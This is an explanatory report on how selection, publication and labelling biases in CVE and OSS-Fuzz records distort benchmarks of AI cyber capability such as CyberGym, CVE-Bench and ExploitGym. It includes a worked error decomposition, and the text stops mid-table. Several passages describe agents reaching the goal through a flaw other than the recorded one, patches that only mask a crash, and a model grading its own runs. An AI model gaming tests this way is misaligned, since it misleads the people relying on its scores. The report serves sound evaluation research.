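# How biases in public vulnerability records distort evaluations of AI cyber capability

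## Public vulnerability records and the AI tests built from them

Many tests of how well AI systems find, reproduce, exploit or repair software flaws take their tasks from public records of past flaws. Such a test measures performance only on flaws that someone found, reported, recorded and could later reproduce. Mistakes in the records can make the score inaccurate even for those flaws.

### What the records contain

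A flaw, or vulnerability, is a software defect that lets someone break a security guarantee, for instance by reading another user's data or running their own code on a machine they do not control. The main public list of flaws is the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. A disclosed flaw receives an identifier, such as CVE-2026-8112, and a short record containing a description, the affected product and some links. People call the identifier and record together "a CVE". CVEs let everyone use the same name for the same flaw. Having a CVE does not mean that a flaw is severe, or even that anyone has confirmed it.

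Organisations called CVE numbering authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, each within a stated scope. A CNA is typically the maker of the affected product or an outside security research group, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a public dataset of CVE records. For example, Microsoft assigns identifiers to flaws in its own products, and the Linux kernel's developers do the same for Linux. Both have wide discretion over which flaws receive an identifier.

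The US standards agency NIST runs a second layer, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in CVE records and adds structured information, a process called enrichment. An enriched entry has a severity score, a flaw type and a list of affected products, though NIST has a backlog and many entries lack some of these. The flaw type comes from a standard catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which includes SQL injection, where an attacker's input runs as a database command, and use after free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released.

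The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns stated properties of a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. Those properties include whether an attack works over a network and what privileges the attacker needs first. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores from 9.0 as critical. People have to judge the formula's inputs, and they judge them differently. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026) shows that the numbering authority VulDB rated the harm to confidentiality and to integrity from CVE-2026-8112 as low. NIST rated both as high because it found nothing in the available information that would limit the harm.

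The CVE list added more than twice as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025, and a benchmark from 2025 contains none of the new ones. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, while the tracker CVE.ICU showed 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. Epoch AI's monthly totals add up to 109,348 by 5 December, more than 2024 and 2025 combined. The monthly count rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November.

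A CVE record alone is rarely enough to build a test from. Test builders also want the fix commit, which is the code change that repairs the flaw, because it helps them find the vulnerable lines. They also want a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows the flaw exists by triggering it. Many CVE records link to neither a fix commit nor a PoC.

That explains much of the appeal of OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects whose developers sign up. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until one breaks it. Fuzzers usually work with sanitizers, which are checks compiled into the program that stop it when it makes an error such as accessing memory out of bounds. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects as of May 2025.

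A CVE record is a written claim that a product has a flaw. The product may be closed-source and written in any language, and the flaw may never cause a crash. An OSS-Fuzz report documents a specific crash, including the input, the build and the sanitizer's output. The report exists whether or not anyone requests a CVE, and many OSS-Fuzz bugs never get one. Tests built from CVEs and tests built from OSS-Fuzz reports therefore sample overlapping but quite different sets of flaws, even if both sets are called "real-world vulnerabilities".

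### From one flaw to a score

*CyberGym* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws in 188 projects. An AI agent (a model that can read files and run commands) receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to write a PoC. One of the flaws, for example, is in a module called dnie, which does not properly check how long a piece of data is after decompression. As a result, the program can write past the end of a block of memory.

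Each step from here can introduce two separate problems, selection and error. Selection means that some flaws drop out, so the remaining ones no longer resemble the flaws of interest. Error means that a flaw stays in but has false information attached to it.

CyberGym's flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, where a report starts with a crash. For that to happen, the project's developers had to sign up, the fuzzer had to reach the faulty module, and a sanitizer had to recognise the fault. These conditions determine which flaws get reported. If the flaw had been a missing permission check instead, the program would have kept running and no report would exist. When human researchers find flaws, what gets reported depends on where they choose to look and whether they tell anyone.

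OSS-Fuzz records the crash in its own database, and someone may also request a CVE. Tests that start from CVEs involve a further round of selection, because a numbering authority decides whether to assign one. People may also enter the wrong flaw type, severity or range of affected versions in the record.

The next step is to find the fix commit, the change that repaired the flaw. Shi and colleagues, whose newer benchmark covers 920 flaws in 139 projects, run a binary search through the project's history, starting from the day before OSS-Fuzz declared the flaw fixed, to find the commit after which the PoC stops working. They discard a flaw if the commit message is uninformative or covers unrelated issues, which removed about half of the candidates and left some 1,400. This step can introduce errors because a commit may stop one crash without fixing the defect, or may fix the defect alongside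 edits unrelated to security.

Shi and colleagues used the last commit before the repair, usually its direct parent, as the vulnerable version. They built this version and the repaired one, and checked that the PoC triggered the flaw only in the older one. They dropped a flaw if a build broke, the PoC failed this check, or the last vulnerable commit was more than ten commits back. This removed another 15% or so. The work was laborious because some flaws came from old systems such as Ubuntu 16.04, where today's agents will not run, and the team had to move them to newer ones.

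Because this benchmark also covers repair, each flaw needed working tests written by the project's own developers, and this requirement cut the set to about 800. A human expert then accepted 74% of those, which gave the first 615 tasks; the set grew to 920 as the pipeline kept running. Given the halving at the start, the initial pool must have held around 2,800 flaws, so the first 615 tasks are a little over a fifth of it. They are unlikely to be a random sample, because they come from projects that still compile and have tidy commit messages and good tests. Such projects may well differ from the rest in how their code fails. But the same filters remove a lot of error, and much of the selection in a benchmark like this is needed to get labels that one can check by running the program.

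The task text is a description for the agent, written from the record or the commit message. If it is vague or describes a neighbouring defect, the agent fails for reasons that have little to do with its skill. The text also sets the difficulty, because a description that names the dnie module and the unchecked length spares the agent most of the search.

The **grader** is a program, or sometimes another model, that decides whether the agent's attempt succeeded. For reproduction, the natural check is whether the agent's input crashes the old build but not the repaired one. This check can go wrong when the recorded fix is not the right one, as happens for some of CyberGym's tasks. The test's designers must also decide whether to count a real flaw other than the recorded one, and that choice changes what the score measures. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from a research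 centre at UC Berkeley, reports that agents often find such flaws in CyberGym-E2E when they have to search without help. The strongest model succeeded in about 60% of cases if any valid flaw counted, and in far fewer if only the recorded one did.

The **score** is usually the share of tasks passed. Every task has the same weight, so a project with fifty recorded flaws in the test counts fifty times as much as a project with one, and the average does not correct for any of the selection in the earlier steps.

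### Four kinds of task

Tests differ in what they require of the AI system, and so in which parts of the records they lean on.

| Task | What the system receives | What the records supply | Usual sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A function or a whole codebase | Fix commit or PoC, as evidence that the code is vulnerable | A correct label, or an input that triggers a flaw |
| Reproduce | A description and the vulnerable code | Description, vulnerable version, repaired version | A PoC that works on the old version only |
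| Exploit | A vulnerable program, often with a PoC or the patch | Vulnerable version, PoC, sometimes the severity score | A captured secret, or control of the program |
| Repair | The vulnerable code, often with a PoC and crash log | PoC, fix commit | No crash, and the project's own tests still pass |

Much of the older work on detection uses datasets of single functions. BigVul collects C and C++ functions from before and after the fix commits that CVE entries point to. DiverseVul covers a wider range of projects by starting from fix commits mentioned in security issue trackers. PrimeVul, with about 7,000 vulnerable functions, applies stricter labelling rules to material from such earlier collections. All of these datasets rely on the inference that a function changed by a security fix was vulnerable before the fix. Labelling functions this way doesn't require running any code, which is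 how the datasets got so large, but it also means there is no crash to reveal a wrong label.

Exploitation tests go further than reproduction tests because the agent must carry out an attack, not just cause a crash. Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, describes CVE-Bench as a set of 40 critical flaws from the NVD in free, open-source web applications. The agent has to attack a live copy of each application. Because flaws are selected by severity score, a critical flaw that NIST or a numbering authority scores too low is left out of the test.

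The newer ExploitGym has 869 tasks from a wider set of sources. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model) lists 502 targets from OSS-Fuzz and from CVE and similar records, 181 from V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome), and 186 from the Linux kernel. The agent starts from a working PoC and has to reach a hidden secret. Agents sometimes reach it through a different flaw, so an AI judge checks which flaw they used. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model that was being tested, which is not ideal.

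Repair scores can include incomplete fixes, although repair looks like the easiest of the four to grade. Given the flaw, the strongest agents in CyberGym-E2E patch it about 80% of the time. Berkeley RDI notes that a small fraction of the patches only add a guard at the line where the sanitizer reported the crash and leave the underlying defect in place. These patches count as successes if they pass the tests.

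### How laboratories and governments use the scores

AI companies use these results when they decide what protections a model needs. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1's performance on its cyber evaluations strong enough to justify additional safeguards against offensive use. The evidence included ExploitBench, which gives the model a vulnerable build and the patch for each of 41 recent flaws in V8. Mythos 5.1 reached full code execution in 222 of 410 runs.

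Another test, an internal one that Anthropic also calls OSS-Fuzz, gives the model an entry point into a fully patched program and no hint about any flaw. Public records still play a part, because the test consists of roughly 830 entry points with known crashing inputs. The model is therefore searching in places where a crash had already been found.

The same card drops CyberGym because models had come too close to the maximum score. Such saturation can hide real differences between models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an outside analysis by Epoch AI, gives saturation as part of the reason people confused the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with those of Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The gap became visible in Epoch AI's index, which combines many cyber benchmarks, once ExploitBench and ExploitGym existed. Combining benchmarks helps with saturation, but it helps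 less with selection bias when the benchmarks draw on the same few sources.

OpenAI uses both test scores and expert judgement to assess its models' cyber risk. In August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments of the coming Astra model, the company could not rule out the "Critical" level, the top of its risk scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that level in September, and the company tightened security and monitoring accordingly. A model at the Critical level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This definition covers a much broader set of flaws than any benchmark contains.

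The card also describes evaluations as a lower bound on capability, since better prompting or longer runs might improve the model's results. This seems right for the tasks in a test, but it does not extend to other kinds of flaws. A model could reproduce nearly every memory crash that a fuzzer has found and still do much worse on faulty permission checks in web applications.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports five capability evaluations, including ExploitGym. It also reports trials by the UK government's AI Security Institute on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model tries to break into. Testers use a range to find out whether a model can chain many steps into one attack, which they cannot learn from a list of separate flaws. The result depends on which network the designers chose to build.

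## Deciding what a test score should estimate

A benchmark score is useful mainly as an estimate of how a model would do on some other, usually much larger, set of flaws, called the target population. A laboratory that is about to release a model needs such an estimate, as does a company that wants a model to review its code. A score can be a good estimate for one target population and a bad one for another, so it makes sense to choose the target before collecting tasks.

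### Four target populations

The broadest choice is all flaws in software that people now run. A government might want this estimate when deciding whether to fund AI repair of widely used code. However, it is hard to decide how much weight each flaw should get. Counting every flaw once gives a flaw in a WordPress plugin with 200 users as much weight as one in a phone's operating system, while weighting flaws by the number of machines they affect almost removes the plugin from the average.

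Defenders deciding what to patch first care about the flaws that attackers use. Past attacks help identify these flaws, but they reflect what human attackers found worth the effort, and a capable model can make a laborious attack easy. Attackers also use weaknesses that have no CVE. According to OpenAI, the simulated networks on which the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 contain unpatched software, misconfigurations and reused credentials. A test built from CVEs will miss reused passwords, because they are not defects in code.

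Undiscovered flaws probably matter most when deciding whether to release a model, because no patch exists for them. OpenAI's "Critical" level concerns such flaws. A model can reach the lower "High" level by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which could include known ones.

Past CVEs are only a proxy for undiscovered flaws, and possibly a poor one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, the set of critical web application flaws. The later GPT-5.6 models did slightly better on it than their predecessors. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a suite in which models look for unknown flaws in current off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges.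 It solved 12% of the medium challenges and none of the nine hardest. Even the FrontierCyber score is not a success rate over undiscovered flaws, because nobody knows how many flaws the products contain.

FrontierCyber was also hard enough to measure later progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a sharp increase with the next OpenAI model. For example, Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

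A company that wants a tool for its own code has the narrowest target and the easiest to describe, because it knows which languages it uses and can see from its bug tracker what mistakes its developers tend to make. If most of its systems are Java web services, a test full of memory errors in C will help little, however many tasks it has.

The success rate also depends on what information the model receives and how many attempts it gets. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench without giving the model the source code, and averages over single attempts because an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to notice. This setup suits an estimate of what outside attackers could do with the model. A company checking its own code would give the model the source code and might pay for a hundred attempts.

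It helps to consider whether underestimating or overestimating a model's capability would do more damage. An underestimate could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, but an overestimate is worse for a company that relies on the model to find flaws in its software.

### Three parts of the error

To work out how far a score is from its target, sort the flaws into groups, for instance by flaw type. Each group $g$ has five numbers:

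- $q_g$ is the group's share of the tasks in the test.
- $\pi_g$ is its share of the target population.
- $p_g$ is the model's true success rate on all the target population's flaws in the group.
- $p^*_g$ is its true success rate on the flaws that ended up in the test.
- $s_g$ is the success rate that the test records.

The target is the average of $p_g$ weighted by $\pi_g$, and the score is the average of $s_g$ weighted by $q_g$. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and removing two intermediate averages, gives

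$$\text{score} - \text{target} = \sum_g (q_g - \pi_g)\,p_g + \sum_g q_g\,(p^*_g - p_g) + \sum_g q_g\,(s_g - p^*_g).$$

The sum with $q_g - \pi_g$ is the composition effect, the error from having the wrong mix of groups. It is zero if the test has the same mix as the target, or if the model does equally well on every group.

The sum with $p^*_g - p_g$ reflects selection within groups. For example, a test might contain the right share of memory errors but include only those with a clean proof of concept, which may be easier than the rest. The sum also reflects chance, since a group with five tasks can happen to be unusually hard.

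The sum containing $s_g - p^*_g$ is label error. It includes errors from a grader that rejects a working exploit and from a wrong description that sends the agent to the wrong file.

The equation is exact for any choice of groups, but the choice determines how much of the sample's error counts as the composition effect and how much as selection. With a single group, all of it counts as selection. Splitting the flaws by language and project moves some of that error into the composition effect, which a test builder can correct by changing the weights. Making the groups finer eventually stops helping, because most of them contain one task or none.

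Here is an example with invented numbers. The test has two groups, memory errors and missing permission checks.

| | Memory errors | Permission checks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test, $q$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Share of the target, $\pi$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| True success rate, $p$ | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.46 with target shares, 0.62 with test shares |
| True rate on the sampled tasks, $p^*$ | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.67 with test shares |
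| Recorded rate, $s$ | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.64 with test shares |

The score should be 0.46, but the test gives 0.64. The test has twice the proper share of memory errors, which this model is good at, and this adds 0.16. The sampled tasks are a little easier than their groups as a whole, which adds 0.05. The grader wrongly fails some good attempts, which subtracts 0.03.

If the test builder knew the target shares, which take separate work to estimate, weighting the recorded rates by them would give 0.48. This is very close to the true value only because the selection and label errors happen to have opposite signs and offset each other. If the builder then fixed only the grader, the estimate would move away from the true value, to 0.51.

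### When the mix changes the ranking

A test can rank two models in the wrong order if its mix of vulnerability types differs from the target's. Suppose model A passes 90% of memory errors and 20% of permission-check flaws, while model B passes 60% of memory errors and 50% of permission-check flaws. If memory errors make up 80% of the test and 40% of the target, and permission-check flaws make up the rest, A scores higher than B on the test (0.76 to 0.58) but would score lower on the target (0.48 to 0.54).

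The lead switches from one model to the other when the two groups are equally common. A buyer who knows that memory errors make up well under half of the flaws in its code can therefore choose B without knowing the exact shares. If one model had led in both groups, it would have led overall under any mix. So scores for each group are worth publishing even when nobody agrees on the weights.

The first results on *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) show how this could happen. The paper compares three agent designs, all running on GPT-4o. One, T-Agent, is a team of specialised agents whose SQL injection specialists had sqlmap, a tool that automates such attacks. Reading a secret table from the database accounted for 68% of T-Agent's successes when it had no description of the flaw, and 30% when it had one. For AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, the share was zero in both settings.

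AutoGPT had the highest success rate over five attempts. If the test had included more SQL injection, T-Agent might well have come first, even though the underlying model would have been the same. The evidence is limited, though, because the best agents solved only a few of the 40 tasks.

### When a bias cancels over time

A biased test can still measure progress correctly if the bias stays the same. The composition effect stays the same when a new model improves by the same number of percentage points in every group. If the model in the table gained 0.10 on both kinds of flaw and nothing else changed, its composition effect would still be 0.16, and the score and the target would both rise by 0.10.

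Models rarely improve that evenly. If the model gained 0.20 on memory errors and nothing on permission checks, the target would rise by 0.08 but the score would rise by 0.16, twice the true gain. This is a danger when developers train models on the kinds of flaws that make up most of the test, because the gains will then tend to be largest on those flaws.

The effect of label error on a score can depend on the model, even if the test stays the same. Suppose a tenth of the tasks have a broken grader that rejects every answer, and that these tasks are otherwise typical. A model that would score 20% with working graders loses two points and scores 18%, while one that would score 90% loses nine and scores 81%. A grader that passes bad answers raises weak models' scores most, because they give more bad answers.

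What a test score should estimate can also change over time. As developers use AI to find and fix the easier flaws in their code, the undiscovered flaws that remain are likely to be harder, so an old test gradually becomes too easy to represent them.

Contamination can also affect scores, because a newer model may have read about a flaw, or even its exploit, during training. OpenAI was worried about this when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, so it built a new set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the release. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%.

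All of these flaws are in one program, so even a test that matched every project's share perfectly would have missed the difference. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws could be harder. OpenAI's usual ExploitBench score also gives credit for intermediate steps, whereas the company discusses the new set in terms of full code execution, a stricter standard.

The gain from Sol to Astra varied less between the old and new test sets than either model's score did. It was about 22 points on the old set and 28 on the new one. But Astra had saturated the old set, so that set could not have shown a gain larger than 22 points.

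### CVE-Bench's sampling rule

Earlier benchmarks had suggested that AI agents could handle about 60% of real-world flaws. In the talk *CVE-Bench*, Kang (2025), one of the benchmark's creators, asked whether that figure could hold for all flaws in the wild. The team took the benchmark's flaws from a single range of dates to avoid sampling bias.

The team started from every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept the critical ones in free, open-source web applications. It dropped flaws that depend on a particular platform, such as Windows, and flaws it could not reproduce.

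When researchers choose flaws one by one, they can easily end up with those that make a good demonstration or suit their agent, even without meaning to. A date range removes that choice and lets outsiders go through the same six weeks of records to check what the team left out.

Most of the other selection effects remain. The flaws all have CVEs, were all rated critical, and are all in open-source web applications. Reproducing each one took 5 to 24 hours of work. When no proof of concept existed, the team worked from the description and any patch, so a flaw with a vague record was less likely to be included. A vague record probably makes a flaw harder for an AI agent too. If so, the score is too high even as an estimate for critical flaws in open-source web applications.

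Flaws drawn from a short window can be unrepresentative by chance. Seven of the 40 came out on a single day, 14 May, and two of those are in the same program, the monitoring tool Cacti. Content management systems such as WordPress account for 12 of the 40. A sample of 40 also gives an imprecise estimate. An agent that solves five of the tasks has a success rate of 12.5%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 26%, even if the 40 were a perfectly random sample.

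An agent passes if it achieves any one of eight outcomes, such as logging in as administrator, by any route, so the score does not strictly measure success on the listed flaws either. In one payroll system, the recorded flaw is in a page for payroll items, but AutoGPT got in through an easier SQL injection in the login form. The score is closer to the share of applications an agent can break into, given that each has at least one critical flaw.

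Kang was right that a score of 60% on a hand-picked set does not generalize to all flaws. A much lower score on CVE-Bench doesn't either, though it describes a narrow population more accurately. How useful that population is depends on the decision. Zhu and colleagues, who created the benchmark, consider web applications prime targets because they are entry points to important services and user data. OpenAI, one of its main users, calls it a limited measure of overall cyber risk because web flaws matter less to real operations than flaws in systems and kernels. The creators' view seems better for a company that runs online shops, while OpenAI's seems better for a decision about a model that might attack hardened infrastructure.

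### CVE-Bench results since 2025

The original results are now outdated. The 2025 paper's conclusion reports a success rate for the best agents of 13% without a description of the flaw and 25% with one, but its introduction gives 13% for runs with a description. Kang put the rates at about 10% without a description and 15% with one.

Less than a year later, GPT-5.3-Codex scored its 90% without a description, in single attempts. OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble running the other six. On the full set, the model would have scored between about 77% and 92%, depending on how many of those six it passed.

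OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to test whether a model is consistent enough for the High level. It judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 87%, was not, and GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass. With three runs of 34 tasks, the two models' scores differ by about three attempts out of 102. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, although OpenAI also considered other evidence in its decision.

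Other groups have reported far lower scores, but these don't contradict OpenAI's. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models using an agent that rewrites its own instructions after each failure. With up to 16 attempts per task, the models solved 25% to 37.5% of the tasks without a description and 32.5% to 45% with one. OpenAI used version 1.0 of the test, while *CyberEvolver* used version 2.1, which corrects faults in the original graders. Because the models, agent and graders all differ, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the models.

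SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, reports the newest published figure, 39.8% for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI does not say which version of the test it used or whether the model saw descriptions, so comparing this figure with OpenAI's 90% would mean little. Comparing it with Grok 4.5's 35.2% is safer if the company ran both models in the same way. The gain of 4.6 percentage points is equivalent to slightly less than two tasks out of 40.

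## Which flaws receive a CVE

Before a flaw receives a CVE, someone has to examine the software, find the flaw and report it. Someone then has to believe the report and request an identifier, and a numbering authority has to assign one. Each step excludes some flaws, and some kinds are excluded far more often than others. A few CVE entries do not describe a flaw.

Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, classified the ways this process distorts statistics about flaws. Christey worked at MITRE and Martin at the foundation behind a rival database, and both were tired of seeing people compare the security of two products by counting entries. They distinguished four biases:

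- **Selection bias** comes from which software researchers examine, what methods they use, and which sources a database monitors.
- **Publication bias** comes from which findings researchers disclose and which of those a database accepts.
- **Abstraction bias** comes from how a database divides flaws into entries. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier, while another gives them ten.
- **Measurement bias** comes from mistakes in analysing, verifying and cataloguing a flaw, such as overrating its severity.

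All four biases also affect AI tests. If a test has one task per CVE, selection and publication bias affect which flaws it includes, and abstraction bias affects how much each flaw counts, because a defect with ten identifiers counts ten times. Measurement bias mostly becomes label error.

### Looking and finding

Few outsiders can examine the software that a bank writes for its own use. Outsiders can probe a hosted service, such as webmail, but usually without seeing its code and only as far as the owner permits. Open-source code is much easier to study because anyone can download it and attack a private copy.

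Many flaws appear to be missing from the public records. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), a blog post about a well-known ranking by the web security group OWASP, lists 1,839,701 occurrences of broken access control (such as missing permission checks) in tested applications but only 32,654 related CVEs. These numbers don't show what share of flaws lack a CVE, because one mistake can occur many times in an application. But a gap this large would be surprising if CVEs covered most such flaws.

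In the programs that people examine, the method determines which flaws they find. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) compared 18,794 OSS-Fuzz bugs with the CVEs of the same projects. Only 9.2% of the bugs had the same flaw type as a CVE in their project. Some of the mismatch comes from CVEs whose recorded type is too broad to match to a crash, but fuzzers and people still seem to find largely different flaws in the same code.

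A single researcher can visibly change the mix of flaw types in CVE records. Christey and Martin describe one who, in August 2008, used a simple method to find symlink flaws, in which an attacker plants a link that leads a program to the wrong file. These reports caused a spike in the number of symlink flaws recorded. A test built from that month's records would have had far too many symlink tasks.

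### Reporting and silent fixes

Someone who finds a flaw may keep it secret. Christey and Martin mention a prominent researcher of industrial control systems who stopped publishing flaws because private knowledge of them gave a new business an advantage. Many flaws also stay out of the records because the maker's own staff find them and fix them in an ordinary update.

Silent fixing means repairing a flaw without saying so. Published rates of silent fixing vary widely, partly because studies measure different things. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 CVEs in Maven, a large collection of Java packages. In 361 cases (43%), the fix came with no link, issue or discussion that mentioned a vulnerability. Projects that fixed some flaws silently and others openly accounted for 59% of the CVEs, so excluding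 secretive projects from a dataset would not remove the problem.

*Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) searched the commit messages of known security fixes for security terms and found none in 15% of the fixes for Wireshark, 37% for Linux and up to 99% for OpenSSL.

Every flaw in the Maven study eventually received a CVE, so the 43% measures how often flaws were fixed quietly, not how many never enter the records. Many quietly fixed flaws are disclosed later. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 31,935 CVEs that link to a fix on GitHub and found that the fix came before the CVE in 97.1% of cases, with a median gap of 18 days. Developers often withhold news of the flaw during this period so that attackers don't learn of it before users can update.

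To count the fixes that never lead to a CVE, researchers would have to start from code changes and identify which ones repaired a flaw. Experts have to read a lot of code to do this, so the samples are very small. *PatchRNN* (2021) reports that a manual check of three versions of the web server NGINX found 23 security fixes, some of them in releases whose notes listed no security changes.

Sometimes developers don't realise that they have fixed a vulnerability. *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) describes a review of Linux bug fixes that nobody had connected with security. Within a few hours, the reviewers found a fix from February 2008 for a flaw with serious security consequences. The flaw received a CVE only in January 2009, after they reported it.

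The Linux kernel was long the best-known example of missing CVEs. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites an argument by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's main developers, that only a small fraction of its security fixes received CVEs. The kernel's developers have since begun assigning their own. No such rate is available for software in general.

### Reports that never become CVEs

Some flaws never receive a CVE even after someone reports them, and this loss is better measured than the loss before reporting. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*, collected 4,033 reports from bug bounty platforms, where outsiders can earn money for reporting flaws, and 3,798 security advisories that GitHub had reviewed. They found no CVE for 59% of the bounty reports and 10% of the advisories. The rate for advisories is probably low partly because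 GitHub imports many of them from the NVD, where every entry has a CVE.

The researchers read 250 of the bounty reports without a CVE. In 70% of them, the project's maintainers (the developers in charge) gave no reason for not requesting one, and in another 20% they pointed out that a fix existed. A fix does not justify skipping the CVE, because people may still be running the old version. In fewer than 10% of the reports, a maintainer thought the flaw posed little threat. In 13%, someone had asked for a CVE and received no answer.

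Including a proof of concept (PoC) seems to help a lot in getting a CVE. Ayala and colleagues found a PoC in 70% of the advisories they read that had a CVE and did not come from the NVD, but in only 8% of the advisories that lacked a CVE for no good reason. The PoC may not be the cause, since people who write one may also be more persistent in asking for a CVE. Either way, flaws that are easy to demonstrate are more likely to end up in the records.

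The form of the proof may also affect which flaws receive a CVE. Of the bounty reports with a CVE, 32% relied mainly on a video or screenshots. Maintainers accepted over half of these with no comment or just a thank-you, compared with 21% of reports based on a custom input file, such as one from a fuzzer. Ayala and colleagues think this favours flaws like cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser and the effect is visible on screen.

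OSS-Fuzz bugs all come with proof, but people rarely requested CVEs for them. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found only 98 bugs with a CVE among more than 20,000. The true number was higher because the study counted only CVE records that link to the OSS-Fuzz report. Many of the bugs also had no security impact. Even so, a test built from CVEs would miss most of what OSS-Fuzz had found.

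A CVE's record can also remain unpublished after the CVE is assigned. Ayala and colleagues found 47 CVEs that were missing from the NVD, mostly because a numbering authority had not published the record. One was for a critical flaw in dompdf, a popular tool for making PDF files. Its public entry was still an empty placeholder about two years after assignment.

### What the assignment rules allow

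Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (current version effective 25 August 2026), a numbering authority should assign a CVE when it has reasonable evidence of a flaw, the flaw is public or about to become public, and the product is within the authority's scope. If the authority cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign a CVE. The rules do not require a proof of concept.

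They treat the kinds of flaw that public records tend to lack in quite different ways:

| Kind of flaw | Position under the rules |
|---|---|
| In software that was never publicly available | Should not receive a CVE |
| In a hosted service | Eligible, and the record carries a special tag if the product exists only as a service |
| Found by the maker and never disclosed | Must not receive a CVE unless someone else discloses it or is likely to |
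| Insecure default settings | Should count as a flaw, though well-documented and widely known defaults may not |
| Insecure settings chosen by an authorised user | Should not count if the setting is well documented or commonly understood |
| Business logic | No special rule, so eligible if it lets someone violate a security policy |

A business logic flaw is a mistake in the rules that a program enforces, such as one that lets a shop's customer use the same voucher twice. The flaw can receive a CVE if it is in shop software that anyone can buy, but not if a retailer wrote the software for itself, because software that was never public is excluded. Companies often write this kind of code for their own use, so the exclusion probably keeps out many business logic flaws, even though it isn't specific to them.

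Flaws in hosted services are eligible for CVEs, but providers have less reason to disclose them. The rules recommend disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when other people need to act. A provider can usually repair its own servers without customers doing anything, so it may decide that nobody needs to be warned.

The maker of a product often gets the first chance to assign a CVE, but it cannot always prevent one. If a flaw is already public and the responsible authority refuses to assign a CVE or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether the flaw is real. If it is, that organisation must tell another authority to assign a CVE. A flaw that only the maker knows about can still go without a CVE, because nobody else can object.

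### Why makers avoid CVEs and researchers collect them

Software makers have a reason to keep their CVE counts low, because customers may take a long list as a sign of bad software. Maintainers of small projects also worry about the extra work and attention. In a survey of 49 maintainers by Ayala and colleagues, 94% said that flaws with CVEs took them longer to resolve, and a third cited public scrutiny and limited resources.

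Researchers can use CVEs as credentials with employers and journals. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies et al., USENIX Security 2025) surveyed 103 people who write or review security papers. Of these, 71% said they try to obtain CVEs for the flaws they discover, and 35% said reviewers had explicitly asked for them. More than half wrongly believed that someone must verify a flaw before it can receive a CVE.

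CVEs may help a paper less than researchers think. Before explaining the purpose of their survey, Schloegel and colleagues showed participants part of an invented paper's abstract. Half read that the method had found "several CVEs" and the other half read "several vulnerabilities". The two groups rated the paper's real-world impact similarly, but when asked directly, 68% said that CVEs improve their impression of a paper. Researchers who expect reviewers to value CVEs will still collect them.

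These opposing incentives affect different parts of the records. A maker that assigns its own CVEs can leave out real flaws. If a product has no numbering authority of its own, a researcher can request a CVE from an authority of last resort, such as MITRE. These authorities often cannot check a report, and the rules let them skip notifying makers that are not numbering authorities themselves.

### How many CVEs the maintainers confirmed

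Schloegel and colleagues also examined all 304 papers from 2020 to 2024 at four leading security conferences that claimed to have found flaws with CVEs. The papers claimed 1,803 CVEs in total. Four security researchers read the records, bug reports and repositories, and sorted the CVEs by how the maintainers had responded. At least two of the researchers judged each CVE.

| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
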